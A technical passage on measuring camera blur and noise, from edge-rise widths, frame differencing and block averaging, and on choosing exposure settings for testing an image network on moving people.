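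To find $\sigma_b$ for defocus, one can photograph a sharp edge between black and white, convert the pixel values to linear light intensity, and measure the width over which intensity rises from 10 to 90 per cent of the full step. For a Gaussian this width is $2.56\,\sigma_b$, so a rise over 5 pixels means a $\sigma_b$ of about 2 pixels. The measurements should cover several distances from the camera and several parts of the frame. If the camera's sharpening leaves a bright or dark halo along the edge, no Gaussian will fit exactly.

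To measure noise, the tester takes two pictures of a motionless scene with the same settings and subtracts one from the other. This removes the scene and leaves the noise of both pictures, so $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the difference divided by $\sqrt2$. A standard deviation of 17 grey levels gives a $\sigma_n$ of 12. Dark, middle and bright areas need separate measurements, as does each ISO setting. *SNIC* (2025), a set of synthetic noisy images, applies this idea more exactly, with a noise model for each colour channel and ISO setting of the raw data. For iPhone sensors, recorded dark frames imitated the real noise better than a Gaussian model of read noise did.

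Averaging the camera's noise over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels shows whether it is white. If white noise has a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ of 12, averaging reduces it to 3. If the camera's noise has the same $\sigma_n$ but falls only to 6, white noise is too weak at that scale by a factor of two. Doubling $\sigma_n$ would correct this but make the noise in individual pixels too strong, so adding noise recorded from the camera is better.

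The tester can combine blur and noise in the proportions that the camera would produce. Halving the exposure time halves both the length of the motion blur and the amount of light. Doubling the ISO setting restores the brightness, but if shot noise dominates, $\sigma_n$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A camera with a $\sigma_n$ of 6 grey levels at 1/50 of a second would then have a $\sigma_n$ of about 8.5 grey levels at 1/100 of a second.

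| Exposure | Blur length $L$ in the frame | Noise $\sigma_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 s | 8 pixels | 6 |
| 1/100 s | 4 pixels | 8.5 |
| 1/200 s | 2 pixels | 12 |

Testing the network on these three combinations, with the blur applied before the noise and any resizing last, gives a first estimate of the best exposure. Testing it on real pictures of moving people, taken at the two best settings, can then confirm the choice.
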